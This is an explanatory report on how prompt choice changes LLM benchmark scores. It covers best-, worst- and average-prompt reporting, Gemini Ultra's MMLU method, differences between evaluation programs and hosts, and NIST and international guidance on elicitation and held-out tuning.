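DSPy chose its examples and instructions using questions separate from the test questions, which avoids the main bias of taking the maximum score. Some bias remains in the reversals, because Aali and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best of the five methods. The 4-point figure avoids this bias because it averages three methods fixed in advance.

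HELM's designers used simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without special wording for each one. A best-prompt score also depends on how hard the evaluator searched for a good prompt, and Aali et al. warn that this could encourage gaming unless evaluators report their search budgets.

### The case for the worst prompt

Ordinary users rarely have test questions for comparing prompts. They type a request once and may not realize that another phrasing would have worked better. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that evaluators should report how badly a model can do when the request is clear and fluent.

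One study took requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, and used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each, which people then checked and corrected. A judge model estimated how likely each response was to beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2% across the original requests and their paraphrases. Its win rate was 54.9% with the best version of each request and 9.4% with the worst.

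Cao and colleagues also found that the worst version of a request was very hard to predict and rarely the same for different models. When the researchers showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst versions of a request and asked which would help it respond better, it chose correctly only 59% of the time. A user is unlikely to do much better without trying both.

The 9.4% figure needs care, however. In the five-prompt example, the worst score belongs to one prompt used on the whole benchmark. Cao et al. instead picked the worst version separately for each request and then averaged the results. A user would have to be unlucky every time to get 9.4%. The figure also depends on the number of versions:

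| Versions of each request | Worst (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

A twelfth version would lower the worst score further, although by less. Random variation in the responses or the judge's verdicts would also lower it. A low quantile, such as PromptEval's 5% figure, depends less on the number of prompts. Sadrieh prefers to measure how much each question's result varies, because a template that is worst overall still does well on many questions.

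### Consistency across variants

A benchmark can also give credit only when a model is right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity’s First Exam* that people need this reliability before they can leave a task to an automated system. Their benchmark from Google has 544 easy questions in text and images, grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

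Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly et al. also kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had answered wrongly in four tries, so the scores do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

The benchmark also covers more than prompt sensitivity, because its variants can change the objects or layout of a picture as well as the wording (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model that counts four mugs correctly but miscounts five has failed a slightly different task. Kelly and colleagues nevertheless show that recent models with nearly perfect ordinary scores can still be inconsistent, which an average over prompts would largely hide.

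### Which prompts to include

Every average depends on which prompts the evaluator samples and how much weight each gets. Lior and colleagues treat all prompts with the same meaning as equally likely, but some are much more common than others in real use. In the five-prompt example, suppose 80% of users write the first prompt and 5% write each of the others. Model A then averages 85% and model B 77.5%, which reverses their order. If the other four prompts share the remaining use equally, A leads whenever the first prompt accounts for more than about 47% of use.

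How researchers generate prompts also affects how much weight each kind of prompt gets in the score. A program that changes separators and spacing can easily produce hundreds of similar templates, which will outnumber a few templates with different instructions. Maia Polo and colleagues generated their 100 MMLU templates with a method adapted from Sclar et al., so the quantiles mostly describe variation in format. They suggest reading the 95% quantile as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve, but an expert could also ask for chain-of-thought and might get a higher score than any template in the set.

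Automatic paraphrases can pull the average down. In the smaller test of OpenAI models by Mizrahi et al., models scored higher with the benchmark's original instructions than their estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. The oldest model, davinci, scored 21 points higher on average with the original instructions. Faulty paraphrases probably explain little of this, since removing them barely changed the rankings of the open models. The benchmark's designers may have written clearer instructions than GPT-3.5 did in its paraphrases.

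Evaluators can make these choices easier to judge by reporting where the variation in scores comes from. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tests 15 models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of few-shot examples, and reports the share of the variance in accuracy due to each of these three factors. If most of a model's variation comes from option order, for example, adding more paraphrases will do little to make its average more representative.

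## What evaluators report and what official guidance asks for

In December 2023, Google used Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90% to present it as the first model to outperform human experts, whose accuracy the benchmark's creators had put at 89.8%. The comparison with GPT-4 described earlier used a different prompting method for each model. The technical report, Google's *Gemini* (2023), gives scores for both models under both methods, in percent:

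| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five few-shot examples | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Chain-of-thought, 32 samples with a fallback | 90.04 | 87.29 |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points with the first method, which uses five examples, and Gemini Ultra leads by almost the same amount with the second. The claim that Gemini Ultra outperforms human experts also depends on the second method, because it scored six points below them with the first.

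In the second method, the model writes 32 separate chains of thought for each question. If enough of them reach the same answer, that answer counts. Otherwise the program uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. For example, if the required level of agreement is 60% and 24 of the 32 chains end in B, the answer is B. If only 14 do, the program uses the model's direct answer, which may be C.

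This fallback produced most of the gain. With 32 chains of thought and no fallback, Gemini Ultra scored only 85.0% and GPT-4 stayed ahead. Google set the required level of agreement on separate validation questions, which avoided the bias of tuning on the test questions. It also ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, but GPT-4 gained only 0.9 points, compared with 6.3 for Gemini Ultra. Google featured this method because it gave Gemini Ultra its highest accuracy, so the 90% is a best-prompt score. On its product page, Google compared that score with GPT-4's five-example score and noted that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

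Some of the other comparisons in the technical report are too close for the ranking to mean much. On MATH, Gemini Ultra scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 52.9% when Google tested it. Google also lists a score of 50.3% for GPT-4 from an outside study. The two GPT-4 scores are 2.6 points apart, compared with 0.3 points between the two models. On GSM8K, Google writes that both models used the same prompting technique, but the table lists a majority vote over 32 samples for Gemini Ultra and extra training plus five examples for GPT-4.

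### One template per program

Evaluators rarely run GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, with the code its creators released. They usually write their own version inside a larger program such as the Evaluation Harness. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, compared four of these programs in a December 2025 newsletter post. They differ in the template, in the system message (text placed before the user's prompt) and in the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. These are the default settings:

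| Program | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Option labels | System message | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness | Yes | (A) | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | A) | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | (A) | None | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | No | A) | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Even OpenAI's two programs differ. Simple-evals also gives two older Claude models a long system message that other models do not get, so its prompts are not fully standardized.

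None of the four averages over a set of templates by default. Aali and colleagues point out that HELM often relies on fixed prompts too. Single-prompt evaluation therefore seems to be the norm for standard benchmarks, although Epoch did not survey how often evaluators change the defaults. A default template gives one score from the range the model could have received, not an average or a best-prompt score.

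For recent models, that range may be fairly narrow on a test like GPQA Diamond. Epoch ran gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. It concluded that prompts typically have little effect on modern reasoning models' scores on simple benchmarks.

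However, the experiment could not have detected a modest effect, such as a shift of three or four points. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so two independent scores would need to differ by about 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the settings question by question would be more sensitive, because every setting uses the same questions.

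### Scaffolds and providers

The effect of prompts is harder to isolate when a benchmark tests agents, because an agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software problems, changing only the scaffold altered results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of that change may come from the prompts, but the figures do not show how much.

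The company that hosts a model can also affect its scores. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, and Epoch found that some returned empty or shortened replies. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same on low, medium and high. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one.

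Epoch describes the scaffold as the biggest influence in one part of the post and the host as the biggest in another. Both could be true, since scaffolds matter for agents and hosts matter mostly for open-weight models, but Epoch did not compare the two directly. It also counted a question as wrong if the host still returned an error after three retries. This makes the host's effect look larger than it is in Epoch's published scores, for which Epoch normally makes sure no errors remain.

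An evaluator who averages over 50 prompts but uses one faulty host could therefore report a precise but wrong score. For agents, Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to assess the most that current systems can do. Evaluators face the same choice with prompts, which they can share across models or tune to each one.

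### Do developers pick flattering prompts?

If developers searched hard for the prompt that gave the highest score, independent evaluators using a standard prompt should get noticeably lower results. Epoch AI tested this on GPQA Diamond with one model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
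| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The developer's score is higher in six of the other seven cases, and it averages 1.1 points higher across all seven. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that developers tend to report favorable results.

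Epoch's test is also lenient. Its standard errors, between 2.0 and 3.2 points, are about what a sample of 198 questions alone would produce, so they seem to mostly reflect uncertainty about which questions are in the benchmark. Both sides of the comparison used the same questions, so much of that uncertainty should cancel out. A stricter test might find a small but real excess.

Still, a gap of about one point is probably too small to include a gain like the one Google got from its 32-sample method. Epoch looked for signs that developers were inflating their scores with majority votes and found none. The evidence covers one benchmark and the best-performing model that Epoch had tested from each developer. It also cannot show how a developer chose its prompt, because a tuned prompt and a standard one may give nearly the same score.

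### What the guidance says about prompts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests leading models for the US government, produced the draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and NIST invited comments until March 31.

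The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 gives principles for designing an evaluation, including comparability between models and "performance optimization", NIST's term for elicitation. The draft also discusses prompt sensitivity and recommends documenting an evaluation's settings. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, quotes NIST's warning that a statistical analysis may leave out prompt format even though it can cause "random or systematic variations".

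Suppose a model scores 80%, plus or minus 3 points, under one template and 74% under another. The margin may correctly describe the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions, but it doesn't account for the change in template. Bean et al. found that only about 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical methods to compare models. NIST wants evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*.

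The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and have evaluators report how performance changes when they reword the instructions. They had tested 14 models as agents, running each task five times, and found that the agents often handled technical faults but remained vulnerable to trivial changes in wording. They also found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy had risen steadily.

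The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, published its own guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. It was the Network's first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance built on the NIST text, which it still cited as a draft.

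The Network separates the scoring of answers from the way evaluators obtain them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the goal. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of learns little from a prompt that works badly for that model. This approach is more flexible than the standard protocols that McIntosh et al. call for.

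Using the same grader does not guarantee fair scoring, though, as HELM's trouble with Claude 3's full-sentence replies showed. The Network partly addresses this by asking evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The sample would need to include answers from every model, because a grader's accuracy can vary with a model's answer style.

### Tuning a prompt without inflating the score

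The Network treats elicitation as an experiment in which evaluators may rewrite instructions, change the format, or adjust how much the model reasons. Evaluators can do this by hand or have a language model propose better prompts. They should first divide the benchmark's questions into separate sets:

1. **An exploratory set** of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out and reading the replies.
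2. **A tuning set**, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
3. **An evaluation set**, typically 20 to 30%, for the final score only.

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. The Network calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The suggested percentages would leave too few questions for the final score on small benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, only 40 to 59 would remain. For a model that is right 77% of the time, the standard error would rise from 3 points to between 5.5 and 6.7. That is more than the average 4-point gain that Aali and colleagues got from chain-of-thought prompts, so the evaluator might be unable to tell whether the tuning had helped. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of questions matters more. Where similar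 questions exist elsewhere, evaluators could tune on those and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

Evaluators should also record every change to the protocol, including settings they later rejected, along with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. Readers could then tell whether a score came from the first prompt tried or the best of 200. Google published Gemini Ultra's results with simpler methods, so readers could see how much the fallback contributed to the final score.

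The Network recommends running each question several times but does not ask for an average over several templates. Repeated runs with one prompt measure only the randomness in the model's output, so an evaluator could follow this advice, report a very small margin of error, and still not know what score a different template would have produced.

### Upper bounds and typical performance

A government assessing whether a model could help criminals needs to know the most the model can do. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards if a model scores at least 60% on a hacking test. The model averages 45% over 20 prompts but reaches 65% with one of them, and the higher score holds up on new questions. Criminals who find that prompt can use it every time and share it with others. If the developer relied on the average, it would release the model without the safeguards.

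Evaluators can also stop searching for prompts too early, so even after careful prompting, a score is closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to its maximum. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

For a company buying an assistant, the average score is a better guide, because its staff will write many different prompts. The Network therefore advises using prompts that resemble real use when an evaluation measures how useful a model is in a product. Elicitation can still help, for instance by correcting a template that real users would never write, but the aim is a realistic score rather than the highest one.

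The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for elicitation that minimizes the risk of underestimating a model (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.2). Developers who sign that chapter have to match both the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the conditions of its expected use. These can require separate tests, because a skilled attacker might build a custom scaffold and try thousands of prompts, while most customers use the model through an ordinary chat window.

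The Network recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, but "worst case" can mean either the highest or the lowest score. In a test of hacking skills, the worst case for the public is the model's highest score. For a system that calculates medicine doses, it is the lowest, which is closer to what Cao et al. measured. NIST's draft avoids the ambiguity by referring to "best- or worst-case behavior" in high-stakes assessments.

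### Practice and guidance by type of evaluation

Whether best-prompt or average-prompt reporting prevails depends on the type of evaluation, and for two of the four types below there is little evidence of what evaluators actually do:

| Type of evaluation | What evaluators do | What official guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark for comparing models | Mostly use one template, which varies between programs | Use the same scoring for all models, and standardize prompts as far as the goal requires |
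| Developer's launch announcement | Choose their own method; Google featured its highest-scoring one in 2023 | Document the settings and qualify the claims |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Unclear | Tune prompts to avoid underestimating the model, and score on separate questions |
| Test of usefulness in a product | Unclear | Use realistic prompts and report average accuracy |

CAISI, a government evaluator, used both its own results and developers' results in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and included an appendix on its evaluation setup. Scores from the two sources are comparable only if the prompts and scoring were similar enough, and readers can check this only when both the evaluator and the developers publish these details.
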